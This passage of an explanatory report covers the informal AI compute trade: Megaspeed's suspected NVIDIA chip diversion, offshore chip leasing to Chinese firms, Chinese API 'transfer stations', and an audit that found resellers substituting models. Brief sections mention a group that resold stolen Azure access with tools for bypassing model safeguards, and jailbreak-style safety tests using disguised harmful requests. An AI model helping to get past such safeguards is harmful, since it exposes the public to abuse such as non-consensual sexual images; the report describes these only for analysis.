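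Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling* cites a report in The Information that NVIDIA introduced Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, to Alice Huang, later Megaspeed's chief executive, in 2022. This was before the United States restricted sales of NVIDIA's AI chips to China. Alibaba was to rent NVIDIA hardware through Huang's cloud business, and the company that became Megaspeed would own the machines. If the report is right, NVIDIA knew from the beginning that a Chinese company was a likely customer, regardless of the name on later orders.

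Megaspeed became the largest buyer of NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware by November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. At $35,000 per chip, the figure from the Earthmade smuggling case, that would be about 130,000 chips. The real number is probably lower, because newer chips cost more and the total may include other equipment.

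The $13.3 billion in Megaspeed's contract records includes loans, customer deposits and data-centre agreements as well as hardware orders. The total therefore does not measure deliveries, and it may count some machines twice.

Two of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and the other is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both work out to about $3.45 million per system. The deposit therefore seems to have covered roughly the full price of the hardware, which would mean the tenant was paying for machines it could not legally buy.

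At that price, each system was probably a full rack, since an eight-chip server in the Earthmade case cost about $281,000. NVIDIA sells Blackwell racks with 72 chips. If the systems were these racks and the two entries do not overlap, they would contain about 76,000 chips, or about two-thirds of the 115,000 that US officials reportedly think China has smuggled in total. The entries do not show how many of the systems arrived.

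Apex prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity and received a claim on some of their assets as security, according to a source who told Reuters that such arrangements were common. The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, pledged its entire business. Speedmatrix had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (about $2.2 billion) at the end of 2024. But if Speedmatrix had failed to deliver, Apex could not have taken the chips without a US licence, because Apex is Chinese-owned.

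### The investigations

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring picked up signs of possible chip diversion. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs opened their own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases. In May, US investigators asked NVIDIA for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list, and US agents visited Megaspeed's premises with Singapore police. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

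It is unclear how well NVIDIA's ban worked. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after the ban, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), but RedState, a partisan site, gives no purchase records to support his claim. McGuire also asked whether the ban covered two subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. Fakti.bg's *Reuters*, a summary of the news agency's reporting, says NVIDIA banned Megaspeed and one subsidiary. Megaspeed has at least seven subsidiaries, so the others may have been able to keep ordering.

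The main published reason to suspect diversion is that Megaspeed imported more hardware than its known data centres appeared able to hold, a finding Tom's Hardware attributes to Bloomberg. The machines could have gone to China, or they could have been in storage or in undisclosed Megaspeed data centres. NVIDIA said it had found no evidence of diversion. In November 2026, Megaspeed said it had hired a US law firm to count its chips and check its compliance. A complete count would help, but given the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, an inspection by investigators would be more convincing.

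Investigators have also had trouble establishing who controls Megaspeed. C4ADS describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Singapore's police warned Huang for giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, but found too little evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations. In November 2026, Straits Times reporters visited the registered address of Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, and found an interior design firm there.

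Who controlled Megaspeed matters because of the 2023 licence rule. If its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, exporters needed a licence to supply it, regardless of who rented the chips. If the parent was really Singaporean, the same purchases could have been lawful.

### The Entity List decision

BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after NVIDIA's own ban. Ten days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained that Commerce had not yet done so, CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports. BIS listed six related firms at the same time: Apex, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand).

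BIS added the seven entities to the Entity List because of a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced computing goods. It did not find that any of them had diverted chips. An Entity List decision is administrative and requires less proof than a criminal conviction. Prosecutors had not announced charges against Megaspeed when BIS listed it.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Hindustan Times says it is unclear what findings led BIS to list Apex. The rental deal would not by itself be evidence of diversion, because US officials had allowed such deals for years.

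The listing makes it hard for Megaspeed to get new hardware and spare parts, but servers already running can stay on. Its scope is also disputed. Pereira reports in *US Blacklists Megaspeed Over AI Chip Diversion and Security Concerns* that McGuire argues BIS left out the footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing US technology. BIS rejects his reading and says that nobody may now export advanced AI chips to Megaspeed without a licence, wherever the chips are made.

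### Other leases in Southeast Asia

Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were both training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres by November 2025, according to a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times. The report cites two people with direct knowledge of the matter, who said that offshore training had increased steadily since April, when the United States restricted the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for China. The companies typically leased capacity in data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran. One operator in Singapore called it "an obvious choice" and said that it was all legal. The report does not give the number of chips.

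A201, a data centre due to open in Malaysia in 2027, shows roughly how large a single lease can be. The New York Times reported that it would hold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA's most advanced servers and was expected to supply a Chinese technology giant, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. If the servers are priced like the Apex systems, and each of those held 72 chips, every $100 million would buy about 2,000 chips, and A201 would have several thousand. A lease of that size would be well above the limit in the November rule, which National Law Review calculates can require a licence for access to as few as 334 of NVIDIA's B200 chips.

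### Renting compared with owning

A tenant can normally spread the cost over the lease and leave electricity, cooling and repairs to the landlord. The Apex deposit suggests that very large tenants may have to pay much more of the cost in advance. Tenants don't keep the machines when the lease ends, but a lawful data centre can get repairs and support from NVIDIA.

Renting chips is less private than owning them, because the provider has billing and usage records and, depending on the set-up, may be able to see the customer's files. A laboratory hiding military work would have good reason to prefer chips in its own building, even if they were older or cost more.

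The greatest risk for a tenant is losing access. The November rule gave data centres 90 days to obtain a licence to keep supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Alibaba is counting on its own chips to limit the long-term damage. DeepSeek is less exposed, because it built up a large cluster of NVIDIA chips before the US bans and trains its models in China, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times.

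US officials cannot disable a chip in Shenzhen, but they can threaten to cut off a Malaysian data centre's future chip supplies unless it ends a lease. Ending the lease does not undo work the tenant has already finished. Alibaba, for example, publishes many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. If it trained one of them in Malaysia, closing its account there would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

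### Is renting safer than selling?

Critics argue that rental defeats the purpose of the chip controls, which are meant to slow the development of advanced AI in China. Companies there were using rented chips to train their best models. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of leaving the route open despite repeated warnings. BIS now takes a similar view. The dangers it cites include faster development of weapons of mass destruction and sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). All of these dangers depend on how the computing power is used, wherever the chips are.

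The scale of the leases strengthens this argument. Lennart Heim thinks the most advanced models need clusters of 100,000 or more chips. Renting can bring a buyer much closer to that scale than smuggling can, because the chips' owner can openly install and connect tens of thousands of them in one place.

Supporters of renting reply that it keeps Chinese companies dependent on suppliers that the United States can influence, and creates records of their use. A ban might push them towards Chinese chips and clouds, where the US government would have neither the influence nor the records. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, warned BIS that American cloud firms could lose their lead and that China had the largest group of cloud providers outside the United States. SIIA represents companies that stand to lose business, but customers who moved to a Chinese cloud would be harder to observe.

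*Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also advised against restricting rentals by US companies to Chinese customers. CSET thought that few Chinese organisations were likely to seek restricted chips through American clouds while the gap in computing performance between China and the rest of the world remained small. It also argued that the 2023 headquarters test had dealt with the greater danger, Chinese cloud firms building data centres abroad. The first argument has become a poor guide to rental in general, since by 2025 two of China's largest technology companies were renting in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed casts doubt on the second, because a headquarters test depends on accurate information about who owns the company.

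Closing the rental route could also increase smuggling. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review ask why anyone would divert chips to China when they could apparently sell the computing power there legally. Their argument has some merit, but the large smuggling schemes of 2024 and 2025 took place while renting was widely considered lawful. Some buyers evidently wanted the chips themselves, perhaps for secrecy or because they could not move their data abroad.

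Renting chips is safer than selling them if someone monitors the customer and is willing to cut off its access. A provider's records are of little use to a government that sees them only after the customer has trained its model. For most of this period, US officials had little routine information about who was using the chips. Even in the Megaspeed investigation, they had to ask NVIDIA for its sales records, and Singapore says it received only "limited" help from the United States with its own inquiry.

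## How does unauthorised resale of model access work?

Unauthorised API resellers open accounts with model providers and sell access to people who cannot open their own or want to pay less. The best-documented market is in China, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers direct access to its models. Tokens there often cost about 85% less than the official price. Shared subscriptions and free credits could explain much of the discount. Fraud explains some of it, and some customers apparently get a different model from the one they paid for. Many Chinese developers also suspect resellers of selling their conversations, but nobody has shown that this happens systematically.

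This trade meets a different need from chip rental. Anthropic's Claude is popular with developers in China, and renting a cluster does not give a Chinese company's programmers access to it.

### Suppliers, resellers and customers

Chinese developers call an unauthorised reseller a "transfer station". It passes on requests much as OpenRouter does, but from a server outside China and without the provider's agreement. The customer points her software at the reseller's address instead of Anthropic's and pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

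*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a chain with three layers. Upstream merchants sell accounts in bulk, and other suppliers provide the phone numbers, payment cards and identities that the accounts need. The transfer station is in the middle. Its downstream customers are individual developers, companies that use it for internal work, app makers, and secondary resellers who buy access wholesale and sell it in small amounts on the shopping site Taobao. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, based her May 2026 account partly on informal conversations with people who know the trade.

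Lenhard (2026) gives a similar description in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, published in June. Lenhard, a software engineer, had dealt with constant abuse of free credits at an AI gateway where he worked, and he traced some abuse of this kind to a Chinese forum where resellers discuss their methods. He divides the middle layer into account pools and transfer stations. An account pool gathers dozens or hundreds of accounts and switches to another when a provider flags one. A transfer station buys capacity from the pool and handles billing and customer support.

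Qian says that most participants handle only one or two links of the chain, and Lenhard found that many run both a pool and a transfer station. Almost all the resellers Lenhard examined use one of two free, open-source programs, one-api and new-api, which companies also use legitimately to share their own accounts among employees. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of 17 resellers used the same programs or similar ones.

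Cheap software and separate suppliers make any single transfer station easy to replace. If Anthropic closes a station's accounts, the pool can supply others. If the owner gives up, customers can move to a competitor by changing an address in their settings. Qian says a new proxy can be running within hours. Chinese law gives owners a reason to stay small. AI services in China need registration and a security assessment, which most transfer stations lack, and Qian says the risk of punishment grows with the size of the business.

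Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the market. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that, according to one occupant of an office building in Beijing's Haidian district, six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude. The ten busiest resellers that Lenhard tracks receive a combined 3.6 million website visits a month, according to an extract from his article, posted on skybrian's link blog. Visit counts don't measure the number of customers, however, and a developer who has set up her software may never need to visit the site again.

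Qian also mentions that Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in April 2026. Traffic from Chinese users may be part of the reason, since she reached Claude from mainland China through a Singapore connection. But Singapore also has many technology companies that are allowed to use it.

### What does one yuan buy?

According to Qian, resellers usually charge 1 yuan for tokens that officially cost $1. At 7 yuan to the dollar, that is about 14 cents, a discount of 86%. At 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the discount would still be 85%.

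Some resellers charge far less. Lenhard ranks the ones he tracks by median discount, and found one package that offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. He gives its rate as $0.13, but he seems to mean 0.13 yuan, or less than 2 cents, per dollar of credit. The table converts prices at 7 yuan to the dollar. Its last column shows how much usage, valued at official prices, a reseller would have to get from a $200 subscription to cover the subscription's cost at each resale price.

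| Offer | Yuan per official dollar | US cents per official dollar | Discount | Usage needed from a $200 subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual price (Qian) | 1.00 | 14 | 86% | $1,400 |
| Tenth-cheapest reseller (Lenhard) | 0.41 | 5.9 | 94.1% | $3,400 |
| Cheapest reseller (Lenhard) | 0.15 | 2.2 | 97.8% | $9,100 |
| Sample package (Lenhard) | 0.13 | 1.8 | 98.2% | $11,000 |

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low total cost. A programming assistant resends much of the conversation with every request, and providers charge very little for text they have recently stored. When a reseller moves a customer to another account, the new account has nothing stored, so the customer pays the full rate for the whole conversation. If this tripled the customer's metered usage, a price of 14 cents per dollar of the provider's price would effectively become 43 cents, and the real discount would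 be 57%. Qian says that some resellers may also inflate usage on purpose, but customers have trouble distinguishing this from the effect of switching accounts.

### Shared subscriptions and free credits

A reseller that bought tokens at the official price would have to charge more than 7 yuan per dollar of tokens to make a profit, so one that charges 1 yuan needs a cheaper source.

One method is to resell access to a subscription. Anthropic charges up to $200 a month for its Max plan, and a heavy user can get far more usage from it than $200 would buy through the API. The provider can afford this because most subscribers use less than their limit. A reseller divides one plan among several customers and tries to use all of it.

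*Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, an article on the forum LessWrong, puts OpenAI's subsidy to a subscription at more than $5,000. If a $200 plan does provide $5,000 worth of usage, the reseller pays 4 cents per official dollar. At Qian's usual price, it would take in about $714, leaving $514 before other costs. It would lose money at the two lowest prices in the table. Bans can also eliminate the profit, because the reseller pays for a full month even if it loses the account after a week.

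Free credit is another source of resold access. Qian describes resellers who register accounts in bulk to collect the $5 that Anthropic gives new API users. At 1 yuan per dollar of credit, each account brings in 5 yuan, or about 71 cents, so this is profitable only if creating an account costs less than that. Resellers also buy other people's unused quotas and exploit discounts meant for companies and universities.

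These sources are better documented than the others. Subscriptions have public prices, and Lenhard saw people farm free credits at his own workplace. How much of the market each source supplies is unknown. To break even, a reseller charging 5% of the official rate would need to get $4,000 of usage from a $200 plan, and one charging 10% would need $2,000. If the $5,000 estimate is roughly right, a well-run reseller could charge these prices without selling its customers' data, although Qian argues that it couldn't. The cheapest packages are harder to explain this way.

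### Fraud and stolen keys

Accounts opened with stolen cards cost the reseller almost nothing. Qian says it is difficult to verify how much of the supply comes from such accounts. Lenhard also describes resellers who pay by card, use the tokens and then dispute the charge, and others who send their customers' requests through a company's unguarded support chatbot, so the company pays.

Thieves also take over existing accounts with stolen passwords or API keys. The losses can be large because the provider bills by usage and the owner may not notice until the invoice arrives. Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* describes three cases. One organisation lost nearly $1 million, a company that tests AI lost $600,000 in credits through a stolen key, and a software architect received a bill for $25,000. Okta sells protection against account theft, so it has an interest in publicising such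 cases. Its *free tokens for sale* also links fake sign-ups to discount token services.

The thief earns far less than the victim loses. At 1 yuan per official dollar, $600,000 worth of usage would sell for about $86,000, and at the price of Lenhard's sample package, for only about $11,000. But since the thief has paid little or nothing for the key, even the lower sum is nearly all profit.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over one such operation. It alleged that they had used API keys stolen from its customers to reach OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and had resold the access with tools for bypassing the models' safeguards. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. In February 2025, the company named four alleged members, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said that users of the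 service had made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. These are a plaintiff's allegations in a civil case. The group's customers seem to have differed from most of the Chinese developers Qian describes, because they were paying partly for the lack of safeguards.

### An audit of three resellers

A reseller can also cut its costs by sending requests to a cheaper model and labelling the answers as the expensive model's. Customers have long complained that some transfer stations seem "dumbed-down", but a bad answer could also be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues tested the suspicion between September and December 2025 and published their results in March 2026.

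The researchers looked for resellers in the code published with academic papers. Among projects from two large AI conferences held in 2024, they found 92 that used model APIs, 21 of which sent requests to at least one unauthorised reseller. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the resellers' web addresses, which led to more papers and more resellers, and repeated the search until nothing new turned up. They found 17 services, used in 187 papers. They left out cloud marketplaces and OpenRouter, whose sources of supply are public.

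Fifteen of the 17 had owners who did not properly identify themselves, and four had closed by April 2026.

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 resellers in depth, calling them A, E and H. (Qian's essay says they audited all 17.) They chose these three because they were popular, publicly accessible and offered all eight models in the test, which came from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They put the same questions to all 24 combinations of model and reseller and to the official APIs, and ran everything three times.

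On mathematics and science questions, E's accuracy averaged 2.64 percentage points below the official API's, and A's averaged 9.81 points below it. Some of A's individual results were much worse. For example, its version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points below Google's on a set of competition mathematics problems.

In the most widely quoted result, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through the resellers. On a legal test, its accuracy was more than 40 points lower through the resellers than through Google's API.

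In a separate test of identity, the model behind all three services matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is evidence against Qian's use of the medical result as an example of model swapping. Zhang and colleagues suspect that, to save money, the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's "thinking", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. That is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the three services' scores were within about 0.7 points of each other, which would be a strange coincidence if each had made its own cuts. They may share a supplier, or something about the test may have affected all three in the same way.

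### How fingerprinting identifies a model

The identity test uses a method called LLMmap. Different models tend to answer the same question in different ways, even when the facts are the same. The tester sends a fixed set of questions to the service and converts its answers into a list of numbers, *v*. A database holds a similar list, $v_m$, for each known model *m*. The best match is the model with the smallest distance between the two lists:

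$$\hat{m}=\arg\min_m \lVert v-v_m\rVert$$

A service fails if the closest model is not the one it advertises. Eleven of the 24 combinations (45.83%) failed. Another three matched the advertised model but were more than 1.25 times as far from it as the official API was. The table shows the failures.

| Model the customer ordered | Reseller | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
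| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat |

Only six of the 11 cases look like a cheap model sold under an expensive model's name. These are the matches with the small open-weight models Qwen, GLM and Gemma, and the two cases in which DeepSeek's ordinary model seems to have replaced its reasoning model. In four others, the customer seems to have received a newer or more powerful model than the one ordered. A reseller has no obvious reason to secretly supply GPT-5 to someone who paid for GPT-5-mini, so these may be mistakes in the resellers' settings or in the fingerprinting.

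The GPT-5 results are also hard to accept. On the competition mathematics problems, the GPT-5 sold by A and E scored only 2 to 8 points below the real one. GLM-4-9B could hardly have scored that high, since Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, solved only 3.33% of the same problems when Zhang and colleagues tested it. Either the fingerprint wrongly identified the model as GLM-4-9B, or the resellers sent different requests to different models.

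The evidence that H replaced GPT-4o-mini with another model is stronger. The fingerprint of H's model matched Qwen2.5-7B, and its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell sharply. Customers would find the substitution hard to spot, because the two models perform similarly on a set of difficult science questions, where Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.93% and the real GPT-4o-mini 44.61%. H is the only one of the 17 services with a verifiable Chinese internet registration, so registration did not guarantee that a service supplied the model it advertised.

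Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six services they set up themselves, three honest and three that swapped models. LLMmap was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so the 11 failures are very unlikely to all be errors. The real error rate could be higher than 3%, though, because the honest test services did nothing unusual. A real reseller might add hidden instructions to each request, which could change the answers without changing the model.

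They also ran a statistical test of whether a reseller's answers could plausibly have come from the official model. This test can detect changes that leave the fingerprint intact, though it doesn't identify the substitute. The answers differed significantly in 40 of 66 comparisons, when about three would be expected by chance. Reseller A failed 19 of its 22 comparisons, H failed 14 and E failed 7. E was evidently much more reliable than A, but customers had no easy way to know that.

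Customers could not have detected this from the price. A charged exactly the official rate for GPT-5, and H charged 9% more than OpenAI for the model it sold as GPT-4o-mini, which looked like Qwen. A charged more than seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, possibly because it mixed up currencies, as a dollar is worth roughly seven yuan. Zhang and colleagues found no statistical link between price and accuracy, although a sample of 24 is too small to rule one out.

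The audit covered a very different market from the one Qian describes. Academics used the audited services, some of the services' models sold at or above the official price, and none of the eight models was Claude. Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that some resellers substitute models, but they did not measure how common this is among discount sellers of Claude.

### Safety tests through a reseller

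Safety researchers often test whether they can prompt a model into helping with something harmful. If they reach the model through a reseller, they may publish results about the wrong model, or about a version the reseller has altered.

Zhang and colleagues measured this problem with 150 harmful requests from two standard collections. They disguised the requests with four known techniques, such as reversing the letters, and sent them to one model from each developer. Another model then scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the answer was both harmful and a usable response to the request.

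The largest gap was for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reversed letters. The official API scored 0.90 on one collection and the resellers about 0.67. On the other collection, the scores were 0.95 and about 0.82. A study that used one of these resellers would therefore have made Google's model look safer than it was.

Some scores went the other way. With one kind of disguise, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through A and 0.02 through OpenAI, but both scores are so close to zero that the difference has little practical meaning.

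The lower scores could come from the same loss of ability that ruined the medical results, so they do not show that resellers add safeguards. Only a usable answer can score highly, which means a model that misunderstands a scrambled request will score lower than one that decodes it and complies.

### Do resellers sell their customers' conversations?

Every request and answer passes through the reseller's server, so the reseller can keep a copy. Conversations with programming assistants are especially valuable for training another model because they contain real engineering problems, parts of a company's code, and a record of which solutions the programmer accepted.

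Several Chinese developers have claimed that this data is the real business and that resellers offer cheap tokens only to attract customers. Qian reports the claim but says that systematic collection and sale remain unverified. She later writes that the data demonstrably reaches other markets, which goes further than her evidence. She points to several collections of Claude's reasoning on Hugging Face whose origin is unclear. They could have come from resellers, but anyone with their own account could also have made them.

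Lenhard quotes an anonymous forum user who describes copying Claude's abilities as an industry worth billions of yuan, in which big players earn hundreds of thousands a day. The user declined to name any companies.

The economics at least make the claim plausible. A reseller might pay 4 cents for each dollar of usage at official prices by sharing subscriptions, and charge 1.8 cents, as in Lenhard's sample package. It would break even if it could sell the record of that usage for 2.2 cents. But the reseller might equally be using stolen accounts, substituting models, or selling at a loss for a few weeks to win customers. A very low price is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it cannot show which of these applies.

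Customers face a risk whether or not anyone is selling data today. Qian reports warnings of fraud and blackmail based on leaked conversations. According to *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, some resellers publish part of their code for business customers with privacy requirements, and many offer to remove personal information from requests. Publishing the code is a good sign, but the customer still has to trust that the server runs the same code, without an added line that saves the text. Some developers avoid the problem by setting up their own proxy.

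### Who buys, and why?

Most of the buyers Qian describes are ordinary AI users, including professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Many have no official alternative. OpenAI's API is unavailable in China, Russia and Iran, among other places. Anthropic does not serve China either, and since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies.

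Payment is a separate obstacle. A user in mainland China who reaches Anthropic's website with a VPN (a service that routes the connection through another country) generally can't pay with a Chinese bank card, and may later lose the account in an identity check. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* takes these details from a comment on the forum Hacker News, but they agree with Qian's account. A reseller gets around both the payment and location barriers, since it accepts WeChat and has its servers abroad.

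Price is another reason to use a reseller. Programming assistants use enormous numbers of tokens, and a student or small start-up may not be able to afford the official rate even where official access is available. Lenhard lists cheap tokens, geography and distillation as the three main reasons to buy. Some customers are therefore companies that use distillation to copy models, but their traffic through a reseller may look much like that of a busy software firm.

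Programmers who are reluctant to put money into a service that could vanish can use free transfer stations, which volunteers or others advertise on technology forums.

The practice has spread into academic research, and peer-reviewed journals and conferences had accepted 116 of the 187 papers. Most of the authors work in places such as China, where the official services are restricted. Zhang and colleagues do not treat using a reseller as misconduct in itself, and they kept the papers anonymous. The research's purpose may be harmless even though the purchase breaks the provider's terms. The scientific problem is that a paper may report results for "GPT-5" when neither its authors nor its readers can be sure which model produced them.

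Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead have co-authors in supported countries run the official queries, or use open-weight models where they don't need the most capable ones. These suggestions are of little help to a programmer in Shenzhen who wants to use Claude at work every day.

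## How do formal and informal supply arrangements differ?

Formal and informal supply differ in six main ways: whether the original supplier permits the deal, whether it is legal in each country involved, whether there is a written contract, whether anyone knows who the end user is, whether an outsider could audit the records, and what the buyer can do if something fails. Deals are often formal in some of these ways and informal in others. For example, a supplier can permit a deal even though the end user is unknown, and a deal that breaks US law can still have thorough records. Price doesn't reliably show whether a deal is formal either, since restricted chips cost several times more in China than in the United States, while resold tokens are usually much cheaper than official ones.

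### The six dimensions

The table describes typical arrangements. The lessor is a Southeast Asian company that rents chips to Chinese customers, and the broker sells restricted chips in China.

| | Authorised cloud | Aggregator | Offshore compute lessor | Chip broker | Unauthorised API reseller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's permission | Yes | Yes | Usually, for buying the chips | No | No |
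| Legality | Lawful, with a licence where one is needed | Generally lawful | Since November 2026, large rentals to Chinese companies need a US licence | Unlicensed export breaks US law, but Chinese law allows the sale | Usually breaks Chinese registration rules; some supply involves fraud |
| Written contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Varies | Hard to enforce, because many owners are anonymous |
| Known end user | The cloud knows the account holder | The aggregator knows its customer, but the model provider may not | The lessor knows the tenant, who may not be the user | The broker may know only the next buyer | The provider sees only the reseller's accounts |
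| Auditable records | Billing and usage | Billing and request metadata | Contracts, billing and usage | Few, and some are false | Possibly full logs, which only the reseller holds |
| Recourse | Support, refunds, courts | Support, within the limits of the terms | Courts, and sometimes a claim on assets | No help from the manufacturer | Switching to another reseller |

Even a suspect deal can be well documented. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, describes a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that a Chinese company pledged as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan in Shanghai. Sending such a rack to China has always required a US licence, and it is unclear how this one got there. Bloomberg entered the serial number from the lender's filings in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made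 the rack. Gigabyte would not say who first bought it.

An authorised relationship can also have important unwritten rules. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that NVIDIA verbally told its overseas cloud partners to keep 51% of their business non-Chinese. An auditor who read only the partners' contracts would miss this requirement.

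A single supply chain often includes both formal and informal arrangements. The Decoder's *Chinese dealers advertise Nvidia's Blackwell processors despite strict US export controls* reports that official NVIDIA partners in Vietnam, Taiwan and Malaysia have served as intermediaries for chips that dealers then sold in China.

### Hard cases

Megaspeed was an authorised NVIDIA partner, but its contract records neither name the end users nor show that any hardware reached China, according to Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals*.

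Formal deals inside the United States can also leave the user of the chips unidentified. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified two NVIDIA customers with Chinese owners. One is RiCloud, whose parent company is based in Shenzhen. RiCloud became an NVIDIA partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was set up, according to Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs*. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 B300 servers for $120 million to a Taiwanese company better known for importing whisky. The deal has a supplier's permission and a written contract, but neither establishes whether the importer is entering a new business or renting for somebody else. The US government has not accused RiCloud or its parent of wrongdoing.

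An application can sell a model's output to users who are barred from the model itself. Suppose a German company has permission to build a translation service on an American model, and a Shenzhen firm that could not open its own account with the model's provider pays the service to translate a washing-machine manual. The sale is ordinary trade, though the provider's terms may still forbid serving that customer.

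How much this matters depends on what the customer can make the model do. An application that only translates gives the Shenzhen firm only translations, but one that accepts any instruction gives it nearly everything an API key would, which effectively makes the German company a reseller.

The application's maker may itself lack permission, like the app makers who buy from transfer stations. Their customers could have a proper contract and never learn that the product might suddenly lose access to its model.

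If an employee lends her work login to a friend, the contract and the usage records still exist, but the records attribute the friend's use to her. The friend has no recourse if the employer changes the password. Sharing the login usually breaks the provider's terms and the employer's rules, and whether it is also an offence depends on the country's computer misuse laws. If she sells the spare usage to an account pool instead, her employer unknowingly becomes a supplier to the resale market.

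A service can break a provider's terms without breaking any law. A student in Canada who splits a subscription with four friends at cost is a closer example of this than a Chinese transfer station, which usually breaks Chinese registration rules too. The provider can close the student's account and could in theory sue, but the police are unlikely to be interested.

Physical goods have long been resold without the maker's permission. Parallel imports, for example, are genuine products that someone buys in one country and resells in another without that permission. In *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013), the US Supreme Court sided with a student who had resold textbooks in the United States that his friends and family had bought cheaply in Thailand. The student owned the books, whereas API customers only have a contract for a service, so the provider's terms matter much more.

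**A deal can be lawful for the seller but not for the buyer.** In May 2026, China banned imports of a gaming chip that NVIDIA had designed specifically for the Chinese market, according to Rambler's *Чипы Nvidia более чем вдвое подорожали на черном рынке Китая*. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports a less clear case, a Chinese customs freeze on chips that the US government had licensed for sale to China. A freeze may be temporary and does not necessarily make owning the chips illegal.

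The reverse is more common in the chip trade. The Insider's *WP* notes that Chinese law does not prohibit the sale of B300 servers, even though exporting them to China without a licence breaks US law. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) says that what Washington calls a black market is "just a market" in China. Calling the whole supply chain illegal is therefore misleading, because the last seller may not be breaking any local law.

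### What replaces an enforceable contract?

Because the sale is legal in China, a Chinese buyer may be able to sue a Chinese seller. Lenders, at least, seem to think they have some protection. The Shanghai bank and a leasing company owned by a local government agency both accepted restricted hardware as collateral, which would be worth little to them if they didn't expect to be able to seize and resell it.

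A Washington Post reporter who visited Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market found a reluctant trader named Wu, who made some calls and quoted about $3 million for a B300 server. Wu said he got his goods from Hong Kong and did not know where they came from before that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. The Insider reports that traders keep servers in warehouses and show them only to customers who have prepaid.

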